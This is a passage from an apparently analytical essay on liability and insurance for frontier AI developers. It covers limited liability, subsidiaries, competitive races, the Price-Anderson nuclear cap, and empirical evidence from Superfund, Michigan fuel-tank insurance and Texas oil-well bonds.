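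If one of the company's models caused a trillion-dollar disaster, the company might lose its customers or its permission to operate. It could still sell new shares to compensate victims, but only at the price investors would pay after the disaster. A bankruptcy court could also give victims shares in whatever business survived, but their value would depend on what that business could still earn. Shareholders would not have to make up the shortfall, because limited liability caps their losses at what they invested.

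Cash is a better guide to what victims could collect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's funds at $131 billion before the listing. Figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) imply that it then raised about $79 billion from new shares, before fees, and would receive another $26 billion from a private sale that depended on the listing. In the example, a developer with the total of about $236 billion to lose would take the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability.

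*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) offers two comparisons. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, which $236 billion would cover. The Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and $236 billion would cover about 1.5% of that. The company also needs the money for computing power and infrastructure, on which EconoTimes reports it has committed to spend about $900.9 billion, including $70.7 billion within twelve months.

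A company's market value can also deter carelessness, because shareholders would lose it in a disaster whether or not victims received it. If a disaster would wipe out a company worth $1.75 trillion, a precaution that halves a 0.2% chance of that disaster is worth $1.75 billion to its owners, so they would gain by paying $300 million for it. The most valuable developers are therefore probably less careless than their cash alone would suggest. But much of the loss would come from the collapse of the business rather than from damages, so it would discourage carelessness under almost any liability rule. This deterrent also depends on investigators tracing the disaster to the company, and it is weak for a developer already close to failure, which has little value left to lose.

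Some developers may also care about more than their own costs. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company is a public benefit corporation. It must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Such a company might pay for a precaution that the cost-minimising firm in Shavell's model would refuse. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic understated to investors how much it would pay for safety.

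### Putting the danger in a subsidiary

Limited liability protects parent companies as well as individual shareholders. A rich developer can therefore reduce what it stands to lose by doing dangerous work through a subsidiary with few assets. In the example, a developer with $400 billion would take the precaution under strict liability. But if it released the model through a subsidiary with $10 billion, and the parent's own money was safe, the precaution would save it only $10 million.

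In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case, the owner had divided his taxis among ten companies with two cabs each, and each company carried only the $10,000 of insurance the law required. When one of the cabs hit a pedestrian, the court did not make the owner pay the rest himself, and the other nine companies' assets stayed out of reach. Courts can "pierce the corporate veil" and make an owner pay, but they generally do so only when the owner has abused the company's separate status, for example to commit fraud.

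Shavell suggests extending liability to parent companies and others who have money of their own at stake and can control what the injurer does. He is less keen on requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets before they can carry on a dangerous activity, because this would exclude firms that could pay the expected harm but not the worst case. The developer with $50 billion, for instance, could pay the $2 billion of expected harm but would fail a test that required $300 billion. The threat of prison might also influence managers whose company has nothing more to lose, although criminal punishment is expensive for society.

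### Evidence from the Bestfoods ruling

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) tests whether protecting parent companies from liability for their subsidiaries makes the subsidiaries less careful. It studies American industrial plants under the 1980 Superfund law, which lets the Environmental Protection Agency make polluters pay to clean up contaminated land, even after a site has closed. A cleanup costs $43 million on average, but some cost far more. The agency claimed between $2.1 billion and $4.8 billion from each of three companies, Lyondell, Asarco and Chemtura. All three went bankrupt, and the agency recovered only a fraction of what it claimed.

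Until 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's site. In some regions, a parent was liable if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. In others, it was liable only on the narrow grounds that allow a court to pierce the corporate veil. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods*, leaving a parent liable only on those narrow grounds or if it had run the polluting plant itself. Parents whose subsidiaries had plants in the first group of regions gained a protection that parents in the second group already had.

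Akey and Appel compared how emissions changed in the two groups of regions, a method called difference-in-differences that removes the effect of anything that changed equally in both. They used data that plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies reported to the agency from 1994 to 2003. They also compared plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals, so that one company's troubles or a shift in the use of one chemical would not distort the results.

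In the five years after the ruling, toxic releases into the ground rose by 5% to 9% at the newly protected plants relative to the others. At plants whose parent companies were publicly traded, the rise was about 17%. The increase included chemicals known to harm people. Output and employment did not change measurably, but the plants made fewer improvements to their production processes to prevent pollution, with estimates of the drop ranging from about 15% to 35%. The plants were therefore taking less care rather than producing more, probably because equipment to prevent ground pollution is mostly a fixed cost.

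Other results suggest that the change in liability caused the extra pollution. It came from subsidiaries with worse records of paying their bills, which are the most likely to go bankrupt and leave a cleanup unpaid. Plants with no parent company showed no increase. Akey and Appel also found no clear change in air or water pollution, which Superfund cleanups rarely concern. Investors seem to have noticed too. Around the time of the Supreme Court hearing, shares in the parents with the most to gain rose roughly 1% more than those of other parents.

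The study relies on plants' own reports of their emissions, although the agency audits them. Most of the records show no ground pollution, which makes percentage changes harder to interpret, but Akey and Appel found a similar rise among plants that were already polluting the ground. The comparison of stronger and weaker subsidiaries is less reliable than the main result because, in each group, the newly protected plants differed from the rest in several ways. Akey and Appel could not determine whether the ruling did more harm than good.

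The study is good evidence that companies spend less on safety when they no longer have to pay for a subsidiary's bankruptcy, but it is a poor guide to how much less a frontier developer would spend. The plants it covered emitted waste routinely and still had to follow other waste disposal rules. A developer facing a small chance of an enormous disaster and few safety rules might respond much more strongly or hardly at all.

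Making parent companies liable would still leave some ways to avoid liability. Akey and Appel cite Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), who argue that the threat of very large liabilities also encourages companies to leave hazardous stages of production to separate firms. Training a frontier model is too expensive for most small firms, but a small firm can adapt or operate a model that a larger one trained.

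### Races and optimists

Competition can make a developer less careful than its assets would suggest. Friedman argues that the first company to release a very capable model may gain large advantages, so a developer that spends time and computing power on safety risks losing ground to rivals that don't. He describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every developer cuts corners although all would prefer that none did. He quotes Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, who held back on robots and AI before concluding that they were coming anyway and that "you can either be a spectator or a participant."

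Suppose the $300 million precaution also delays the release and lets a rival take $1 billion of profit from the developer. The precaution now costs the developer $1.3 billion, but it still costs society only $300 million, because the rival gains the profit the developer loses. Under strict liability, even a developer that could pay the whole $1 trillion would save only $1 billion in expected damages, so it would skip the precaution. Under negligence, it would save $2 billion and take the precaution, but only if the court did not count the lost profit as part of the burden of taking care. A developer would need at least $650 billion in assets for negligence to work in this case.

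If every developer took the precaution, none would fall behind because of it. But a rival with too few assets to pay damages has little to lose from liability, so it can skip the precaution and release its model sooner. Developers that could pay may then feel pressure to skip it too, even if they have only one such rival. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will not slow frontier model development on its own and that it wants most measures of this kind to cover the whole industry.

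Developers also disagree about how dangerous their models are. Trout argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risk, a point he takes from van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung. This is a form of the winner's curse, in which the bidder who wins an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated what the prize is worth.

Suppose five developers could each earn $1.5 billion by releasing a model with a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, so none of them should release it. Their own estimates of the risk are 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.35%, which are correct on average. The two most optimistic developers expect harm of $500 million and $1 billion, so they release the model. They would do so even if they could pay for all the harm, because they underestimate the risk. Trout proposes compulsory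 insurance, which would make developers pay a premium in advance based on an insurer's estimate of the risk.

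## Does a liability cap protect victims or weaken the incentive for safety?

A cap forgives part of what companies owe, which seems an odd response when they can't pay for the harm they cause. In return, lawmakers usually require the industry to guarantee the money up to the limit. The best-known example is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957. *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report to Congress by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), explains that the law's supporters wanted to ensure there was enough money for the public after a nuclear accident and to remove the fear of enormous claims that kept private companies out of nuclear power.

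### How the Price-Anderson Act works

Suppose an accident at a large American reactor spreads radiation over nearby towns. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes where the money for victims would come from. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors.)

The first $500 million comes from private insurance, which the owner must hold for each site. The NRC's *Increase in the Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* raised this figure from $450 million, because the law ties it to the most that private insurers will sell. Only one pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, offers this insurance. In 2025, its average annual premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million.

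If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme split the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. These payments, called retrospective premiums because they are due only after an accident, would raise about $15 billion. If that is not enough, owners can be charged a 5% surcharge. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total, including the first $500 million and the surcharge, at about $16.3 billion. But no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any one year, so collecting the full premiums would take more than six years.

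The industry owes nothing for damages above $16.3 billion. Beyond that, the Act commits Congress only to consider whether to pay victims more, and it does not specify where the money would come from.

The Act also channels liability to reactor owners, who must assume all liability for nuclear damage to the public, even if, say, a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. After a severe release, they must give up most of their legal defences, which makes their liability strict. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) lists the thresholds for this, which include at least five people killed or hospitalised within 30 days and $5 million of damage outside the plant. Ordinary state tort law governs smaller accidents.

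Channelling reassures the other funders of a nuclear project, as long as they trust it. In July 2026, nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Japanese funding for new reactors in Tennessee and Alabama had run into trouble. The lenders feared they might be liable for a meltdown. American officials had told them they would not be, but had not put that promise in legal terms.

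Congress originally expected the Act to last ten years, while the industry established itself. It has since extended the Act five times, most recently in 2024, by 40 years. The NRC can bring new reactors into the scheme until 31 December 2065, and reactors already in it stay covered as long as they operate.

### What victims get from the bargain

The largest test so far came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. When the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area, the insurers already had money available for them. Adjusters advanced living expenses to families and asked them to return what they didn't spend, and some families returned a total of several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over residents'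 economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. The NRC reports that the insurers paid a total of about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

This is how a scheme for compensating victims is meant to work. The money was there before the accident, families received some of it when they needed it, and they did not have to find out whether the operator, the designer or a supplier was to blame. But the insurers spent only about half of the $140 million they had available. No American accident has drawn on the retrospective premiums, so nobody knows how smoothly the owners of 95 reactors would pay for a disaster at another owner's plant.

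An accident as damaging as the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan would exceed the American liability cap. Fukushima has done more than $90 billion of damage to the public. If one American reactor caused that much harm, the $16.3 billion available under the cap would cover about 18% of it. Fukushima involved three reactors, and the Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar accident at one American site would be $47.8 billion. Full compensation would still require more than $42 billion from Congress. Victims could not claim on their home insurance either, because American property policies exclude nuclear accidents.

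European countries use a similar structure with smaller sums. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021) sets out the terms of the Paris Convention, a 1960 treaty that now has 16 members. The operator alone is liable, whether or not it was at fault, and must hold insurance or other security. Since 2022 the treaty has required countries to make operators liable for at least €700 million, up from about €6 million. Thirteen of the members have also joined the Brussels supplementary convention, which adds public money. The country where the reactor stands raises the total to €1.2 billion, and the members jointly contribute a further €300 million. People with radiation injuries now have 30 years to claim instead of ten. Insurers in most member countries would not cover the extra years, so operators must guarantee that money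 in other ways.

Some countries set no cap at all. These are the terms for large nuclear power plants, with the foreign figures from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026):

| Country | Limit on liability | Money guaranteed in advance | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About $16.3 billion, shared by the industry | $500 million of insurance per site, then payments from all reactor owners | Whatever Congress decides |
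| France | €700 million | €700 million | Raises the total to €1.2 billion, then €300 million jointly |
| Germany | None | €2.5 billion | Up to €2.5 billion, then €300 million jointly |
| Japan | None | ¥120 billion | Whatever parliament decides, plus an international fund |

Germany's system suggests that victims gain little from a liability cap. German operators must guarantee €2.5 billion, which is more than all three European tiers provide in France, and victims can pursue the operator's other assets if their losses exceed that amount. Compulsory insurance ensures that the money is there, and strict liability with channelling means victims don't have to establish who was at fault. A country can have all of these protections without limiting what the operator owes.

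Unlimited liability does not guarantee full payment. Japanese operators must hold only ¥120 billion of security, less than $1 billion, and the Japanese government had to provide money after Fukushima. Geoffrey Rothwell, a Stanford economist, defends the US Price-Anderson Act partly on these grounds. *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, summarises the argument that without the Act, a company would buy what insurance it could, and bankruptcy would limit the rest of its liability to the value of the firm. Victims of a bad accident would probably get less than the $16.3 billion they can claim now.

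That argument is stronger for making other reactor owners contribute than for capping liability. Owners might well refuse to join a pool that exposed them to unlimited bills for other companies' accidents, but Congress could limit what they pay and still let victims pursue the company whose reactor failed. Insurers do not need the cap either, since each policy has its own limit. The cap mainly protects the operator's remaining assets once the insurance and the pool have run out. The compensation case for a cap therefore depends on whether companies would refuse to build reactors without it, but if no reactors were built, there would be no victims of reactor accidents to compensate.

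### What the cap does to safety

On the deterrence view, a cap causes two problems, which Heyes and Liston-Heyes describe in *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000). Companies build too many plants because they don't pay for all the risk. They also spend too little on running them safely, especially on stopping a bad accident from getting worse, because they pay no damages for harm beyond the cap.

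The American pool weakens the incentive for safety well before the damage reaches the $16.3 billion ceiling. The owner whose reactor failed pays the same amount per reactor as every other owner. Between $500 million and the ceiling, every extra $95 million of harm costs that owner about $1 million for each reactor it owns.

Dubin and Rothwell's 1987 study models how a nuclear utility's liability affects when it makes safety upgrades. After Three Mile Island, the NRC told utilities to introduce better control-room displays, emergency procedures and response centres, but set no common deadline. The study assumes that these upgrades would reduce the annual chance of an accident from 0.03% to 0.027%, and calculates when a return-maximising utility would make them. At the time, an owner's share of the liability pool was at most $5 million per reactor, and the average utility in the model waited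 3.8 years. Raising the share to $65 million shortened the wait only to about 3.6 years. With a 30% discount on the $65 million for making the upgrades, the wait fell to less than 1.7 years.

These are calculations rather than observations, and Dubin and Rothwell assumed that utilities could not pass the payments on to their customers. Still, the calculations suggest that a legislator who wants safer plants should consider how a pool divides the bill as well as the size of the bill. Congress has since raised the maximum payment more than thirtyfold but kept the shares equal.

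An operator has reasons besides liability to fear an accident. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island was estimated to cost $1 billion, about fourteen times what the insurers paid to the public. The owner also arranged to borrow up to $412 million to buy replacement electricity. Anthony Heyes, writing in the magazine Regulation (2002), accepts that an operator would suffer heavy losses even with the cap, but points out that they would be far less than the $100 billion of damage a worst-case accident could do. He found little or no hard evidence on whether the cap has made plants less safe.

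Regulators can also make up for a weak financial incentive by inspecting plants and enforcing rules. Heyes thinks the cap shifts this job onto the NRC, and doubts that regulators do it well. He quotes evidence from a 1990s Canadian court case challenging a similar cap. The economist Ralph Winter testified that an internal memo from Ontario Hydro showed the utility had discretion over safety even under regulation, and looked for cheaper alternatives to spending more.

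The American scheme almost entirely separates payment from punishment for private contractors that run nuclear facilities for the Department of Energy. The government pays for any damage to the public, up to $16.6 billion. To keep the contractors careful, the department can fine them for safety violations, and staff who knowingly and wilfully break the rules can face criminal penalties. This resembles the proposals to separate what injurers pay from what victims receive, but the penalties depend on having the right safety rules.

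### How large is the subsidy?

A reactor owner with capped liability saves money every year because it does not have to insure against the largest accidents. Economists treat this saving as a subsidy, and its size would measure how much of the risk the owner is ignoring. Dubin and Rothwell (1990) tried to estimate the subsidy in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*.

Dubin and Rothwell estimated the subsidy from the liability cap using two figures. One was the premium for the first $160 million of cover, which reflects the accidents insurers expect to pay for, and the other was the NRC's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. They fitted a curve through both to estimate how likely accidents of every size were, then calculated the expected damage above the cap. They put the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, when the cap was $560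 million, and $22 million after Congress raised the cap to $7 billion in 1988.

Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment on that article, found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance policies. They had assumed that the insurers paid only for accidents that did less than $160 million of damage. In fact, the insurers paid for the first $160 million of damage from any accident. If an accident did $1 billion of damage, the insurers would owe $160 million, but on Dubin and Rothwell's reading they would owe nothing.

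An insurer's expected payout is the expected damage from accidents below $160 million, plus $160 million times the chance of a larger one. After overheads, the premium implied an expected payout of about $280,000 per reactor per year. Dubin and Rothwell left out the second term, so smaller accidents had to account for all of the $280,000. This distorted the whole curve, making accidents look more common than the premium implied, including those large enough to exceed the cap. With the correction, the estimated subsidy fell to about $13.3 million before the 1988 change and $2.3 million after it.

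The corrected figures are more consistent with the policies, but they may be no more accurate. Heyes later called both sets of estimates, including his own, unreliable at best because they assume that insurers know the true odds of an accident and price their policies accordingly. He thinks nobody knows those odds. In a parallel study of a Canadian reactor, Heyes and Liston-Heyes put the subsidy at anywhere from C$0.67 million to C$208 million a year, depending on which experts they believed about the chance and size of a worst-case accident.

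In 2002 Heyes guessed that the American subsidy was between 0.5 and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a large reactor that generates 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, Dubin and Rothwell's estimate of $22 million comes to less than 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the corrected estimate of $2.3 million comes to about 0.03 cents. Both published estimates for the period after 1988 are thus below his range. The studies are good evidence that the subsidy exists but very weak evidence of its size. The method would work even less well for AI, because insurers have no comparable history of pricing AI catastrophes and experts disagree more about the worst case.

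### A cap for AI developers

Trout argues that AI should follow the nuclear example. He would make frontier developers strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, and would require them to carry insurance for this liability. He calls these events Critical AI Occurrences. A statute might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, or whether they involved weapons of mass destruction or critical infrastructure.

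Trout argues that a cap need not make developers careless, because insolvency already limits what they pay. If the law set the cap well above what a developer owns and required insurance up to it, the developer would have more at stake than it does now. He adds that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that AI may benefit society enough to justify keeping them affordable. He also doubts that very high liability would make developers much safer. Above a cap of, for example, $200 billion, he expects them to scale back their work rather than take more care.

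In the running example, a developer can spend $300 million to halve a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, which prevents $1 billion of expected harm. Suppose the law caps strict liability at $200 billion, the developer insures all of it, and the insurer lowers the premium for a safer model. The precaution then saves the developer $200 million (0.1% of $200 billion). That is four times what it would save a developer with only $50 billion and no insurance, so Trout is right that the cap with insurance improves on the present situation. But the precaution still costs the developer more than it saves, so the developer won't take it unless the cap is at least $300 billion.

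The result changes with the price of the precaution:

| Cost of halving the risk | Worth it for society? | $50 billion in assets, no insurance | $200 billion cap, fully insured | $1 trillion liability, fully payable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Yes | Skips it | Takes it | Takes it |
| $300 million | Yes | Skips it | Skips it | Takes it |
| $2 billion | No | Skips it | Skips it | Skips it |

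With a $200 billion cap and a $1 trillion harm, a developer takes only those precautions that prevent at least $5 of expected harm for every dollar they cost. Trout's claim that a higher cap would lead to little extra care is therefore true only if few precautions prevent between $1 and $5 of expected harm per dollar. Trout gives no evidence of this, and offers $200 billion only as an illustration. It may still be true, because there may be some cheap and very effective measures, such as securing a model's files, beyond which nothing helps except long delays.

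Under a cap, liability gives developers no incentive to take some precautions, however cheap they are. Suppose that for $100 million a developer could build a system that shuts down every copy of a misbehaving model, and that this would limit the disaster to $400 billion and reduce expected harm by $1.2 billion. The developer would still owe the capped amount of $200 billion, so the system would save it nothing in damages. Heyes and Liston-Heyes identified this problem in reactor accidents where the damage keeps growing after it passes the cap.

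A capped negligence rule would do better here, provided courts knew about these measures and expected developers to use them. By taking reasonable care, a developer would avoid a 0.2% chance of owing $200 billion. That is an expected saving of $400 million, enough to pay for either the $300 million precaution or the shutdown system. But victims of a careful developer would again receive nothing, whereas Trout's strict liability would give them $200 billion to share.

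Even if Trout is right that more liability would not produce more care, the cap could still do damage by removing a reason not to release dangerous models. Without the precaution, the model in the example has an expected cost to others of $2 billion. A developer that expected to earn $1 billion would release it if it had to buy only $200 billion of cover, because a fair premium would be $400 million. If it had to insure the whole $1 trillion, the premium would be $2 billion and it would not release the model. Trout would count that decision as a loss if the model brought the world more than $1 billion of benefits beyond what the developer earned. Otherwise, the cap would have led to the release of a model that does more harm than good.

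Weil opposes a liability cap and thinks a developer should not deploy a model if it can't get affordable insurance or persuade investors to provide the money instead. Trout worries that uncapped liability would prevent too many deployments, while Weil sees preventing deployments in such cases as a reason to prefer it.

Removing the cap would achieve little by itself. A developer with $50 billion and no insurance can lose only $50 billion, whether the law sets a limit of $200 billion or none. A $200 billion cap changes the decision only for a developer that could pay at least $300 billion, more than even Anthropic's estimated $236 billion. For developers that could pay less, Trout and Weil disagree mostly about how much insurance the law should require. Insurance up to Trout's cap would already have to be 400 times the $500 million per site that private nuclear insurers offer.

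Trout would make developers exclusively liable because earlier research finds that they are usually best placed to prevent harm, especially as models become more autonomous and their users have less control. Exclusive liability also means that insurers need not worry about one disaster triggering several policies, so they can commit more money to the developer's policy, which helps victims collect. But a company that removed a model's safeguards before selling it on might owe the victims nothing, although it could have prevented the disaster at the lowest cost.

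Weil rejects a nuclear-style cap outside the nuclear industry mainly because regulators know how to make reactors safe. He notes that nuclear power has proved much safer than coal or gas, although he thinks strict rules have almost entirely stifled the industry. If a regulator knows that a $300 million precaution halves the risk, it can order the company to take it, so it matters much less that a cap has made the precaution unprofitable. The NRC did this when it required new safety systems after Three Mile Island. In Dubin and Rothwell's model, liability affected only how soon utilities installed them.

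Weil argues that no set of rules short of a global ban on development beyond a certain level would ensure that the most capable AI models are safe. If he is right, nobody has yet found many of the precautions that matter, so a regulator cannot require them. A developer whose liability was capped at $200 billion would have little financial reason to look for a precaution that cost $300 million, because using it would cost the developer more than it saved in expected liability.

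A cap would do less damage once regulators had learned which precautions work and could enforce them. Congress capped nuclear liability in 1957 but did not pass the law that Weil credits with strengthening nuclear regulation until 1974. If legislators followed the same order for AI, they would weaken developers' incentive to look for better precautions when regulators knew least about what to require.

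## What does compulsory insurance do for victims, and what does it do for safety?

Trout and Weil disagree about caps, but both would make frontier developers buy insurance. Such a law can easily compensate victims without improving safety, or the reverse. It makes money available for victims if the insurer is solvent and the policy covers the accident. It may also make the developer more careful, but only if taking care lowers the premium or is a condition of getting cover.

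### Why the premium has to follow the risk

Suppose the law makes a developer liable for up to $300 billion and requires it to insure the whole amount. The developer's model has the same 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster as before, so a fair premium is $600 million. If the insurer charges according to risk, spending $300 million to halve that chance cuts the premium by $300 million, and the precaution just pays for itself. If the insurer charges $600 million whatever the developer does, the precaution saves the developer nothing. After a disaster, victims would share $300 billion in either case.

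A flat premium can be worse for safety than no insurance. An uninsured developer with $50 billion would save $50 million in expected losses by halving the risk, so it would pay for a precaution that cost $40 million. With full cover at a flat premium, it would have no financial reason to do so.

Most insurers notice some precautions and miss others. If the premium falls by only half as much as the reduction in risk warrants, the firm needs $600 billion of cover for the $300 million precaution to be worthwhile.

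In 2005, Shavell compared compulsory insurance with minimum asset requirements and found that insurance is the better rule if insurers can observe how careful a firm is. A high asset requirement would shut out the developer with $50 billion, even though it could easily pay a $600 million premium. If insurers can't observe care, full insurance removes the firm's own stake in avoiding accidents. An asset requirement may then produce more care, because it gives every firm something to lose.

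Boomhower (2015) explains in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* that insurance still has some effect when insurers cannot observe how careful a firm is. The premium then works like a tax on the activity. It drives out firms whose revenue would not cover the harm they are likely to do, but it does not make the remaining firms more careful. In the example, if cover cost $600 million, a developer that expected to earn $200 million from the model would not release it, while one that expected to earn $1 billion would release it without the precaution.

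The effect of insurance also depends on what the company can be held liable for. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) responded to a state policy paper's suggestion that encouraging insurance could make AI companies bear the costs they impose on others, arguing that companies have no reason to insure against harm they will never have to pay for. Making insurance compulsory does not solve this, because the premium reflects what the insurer expects to pay out rather than the harm the company might do. If gaps in the law led courts to hold the developer liable for only one disaster in ten, a fair premium for $300 billion of cover would be $60 million, and halving the risk would save the developer $30 million.

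Under a negligence rule, $150 billion of cover would be enough to make the precaution worthwhile, because an insurer could cut a careful developer's premium to almost zero. But that developer's victims would get nothing from the policy.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan

The best evidence that insurance pricing affects safety comes from leaks in underground fuel tanks. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered tank owners to show that they could pay at least $1 million for a leak. They could buy private insurance or join a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up nearly identical funds, which charged owners a nominal fee and got most of their money from a tax on motor fuel. Such funds typically charged about $100 per tank per year, whether the tank was rusting steel or new fibreglass.

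By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax to keep its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compares what happened next in the three states. The state funds and private insurance covered similar amounts for cleaning up leaks and compensating neighbours, which makes the comparison an unusually good test of what risk-based pricing adds.

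Private insurers charged much more for riskier tanks. In 1997 one insurer refused to cover a typical three-tank steel system from 1975, and two others wanted $3,800 and $5,610 a year for it. The same two charged $825 and $1,320 a year for a new fibreglass system. A past leak also raised the premium.

| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Change |
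|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private, priced by risk | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois | State fund, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana | State fund, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

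About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from owners closing their leakiest sites sooner, though owners in all three states closed a similar share of their sites overall. The rest came from sites that stayed open, where Michigan's owners got rid of more old tanks. The premiums gave them a reason to do this, since replacing three 25-year-old tanks a year early saved about $3,300 in insurance and cost roughly $2,700 in financing.

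The study follows only one state's switch, and Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. Owners with private insurance might also have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, because the penalty for not reporting a leak was $11,000 a day and regulators required an inspection for leaks whenever an owner removed a tank. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that insurance can work where fines do not, since small firms escape fines by going bankrupt. Boomhower reports that this second paper found fewer leaks in seven states after they made owners buy private insurance, though with less detailed data.

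The state funds could have refused to pay owners who broke the safety rules, but they rarely did. William Foskett, an official at the Environmental Protection Agency, told the researchers that withholding the money would have left the pollution in the ground. He considered paying for clean-ups more important than punishing the owners. This makes sense if the main goal is compensation, but it meant that an owner could neglect a tank and still have the state pay for the leak.

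### Oil wells in Texas

To deal with companies that go bankrupt and leave pollution behind, Texas took a different approach and required oil and gas producers to hold surety bonds. The producer pays an insurer an annual fee, and the insurer promises to pay the state, up to the value of the bond, if the producer goes out of business without cleaning up. If the insurer has to pay, it then tries to recover the money from the producer, which an ordinary liability insurer would not do.

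Until 2002 most producers avoided this requirement, usually by paying $100 a year under an option for firms with good records. A law passed in June 2001 ended that option, and from March 2002 every producer needed a bond by its next annual licence renewal. A producer with up to ten wells could cover them all with a $25,000 bond. Insurers typically charged 1% to 2.5% of a bond's value each year, but the fee could exceed 10% or 15% for producers with weak finances or poor safety records. A $25,000 bond cost $500 a year at 2% and $3,750 at 15%. The higher amount was a large expense for the one in five producers with revenues below about $27,000 a year.

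*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used state records to measure the rule's effects. The rule pushed 5 to 7 of every 100 firms out of the industry, on top of the 10 or so that left in a normal year. Of the smallest fifth of producers, 28% left in the year the rule took effect, up from about 17% the year before. The rate for the largest fifth stayed at about 7%. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

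Pollution also fell. The figures that Boomhower, in the *Online Appendix*, reports are large:

- The number of unplugged wells that departing firms abandoned, relative to the number of leases they had operated, fell by 65%.
- Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter.
- Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs. Measured against Louisiana, which did not change its rules, the fall was 51%.

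Some of this improvement came from careless firms leaving, but the firms that stayed also seem to have become more careful. In the 2015 version of the study, blowouts fell by 67% overall and by 62% among firms that stayed in business throughout. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers' violations fell while large drillers' did not. The theory of judgment-proof firms predicts this difference, since large drillers could already pay for the damage they did.

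The evidence about which firms left is stronger than the evidence about pollution. The state had assigned renewal dates long before, so firms could not choose when the rule would reach them, and Boomhower could compare exits just before and after it took effect. The pollution figures mostly compare the years before and after the law, and other things might have changed in that time, though Boomhower checked the other oil and gas rules that Texas introduced in 2001 and 2002 and found that they were mostly procedural.

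The bonds were much less successful at paying for clean-up. The Pulitzer Center (2021) reported that they covered only a sixth of Texas's clean-up costs in 2015. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan, 2026) reported that the bill for plugging and cleaning up abandoned wells in the state was $202 million by May 2026, with taxpayers bearing a growing share. Ho, in *Managing Environmental Liability*, found that in 11 of 13 states, bonds were too small to cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well.

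The size of the guarantee therefore matters less for safety than one might expect, if the fee is large relative to the firm's income and rises with its risk. However, both studies concern small firms and common accidents. An insurer can learn from thousands of leaks that old steel tanks are dangerous, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes.

### Insurers as private regulators

Besides setting the premium, insurers can influence safety by inspecting a company, requiring particular precautions, refusing to pay for certain kinds of loss or declining to cover the company at all. Where insurance is compulsory for an activity, a company that no insurer will cover has to stop that activity.

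*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might work for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. Insurers of other risks often rely on an annual questionnaire and a history of claims. Neither is much use for agents, because the length of the tasks they can complete is doubling roughly every four months. The paper proposes that insurers test the systems repeatedly, hire people to try to make them misbehave, and use the results in place of the missing claims data.

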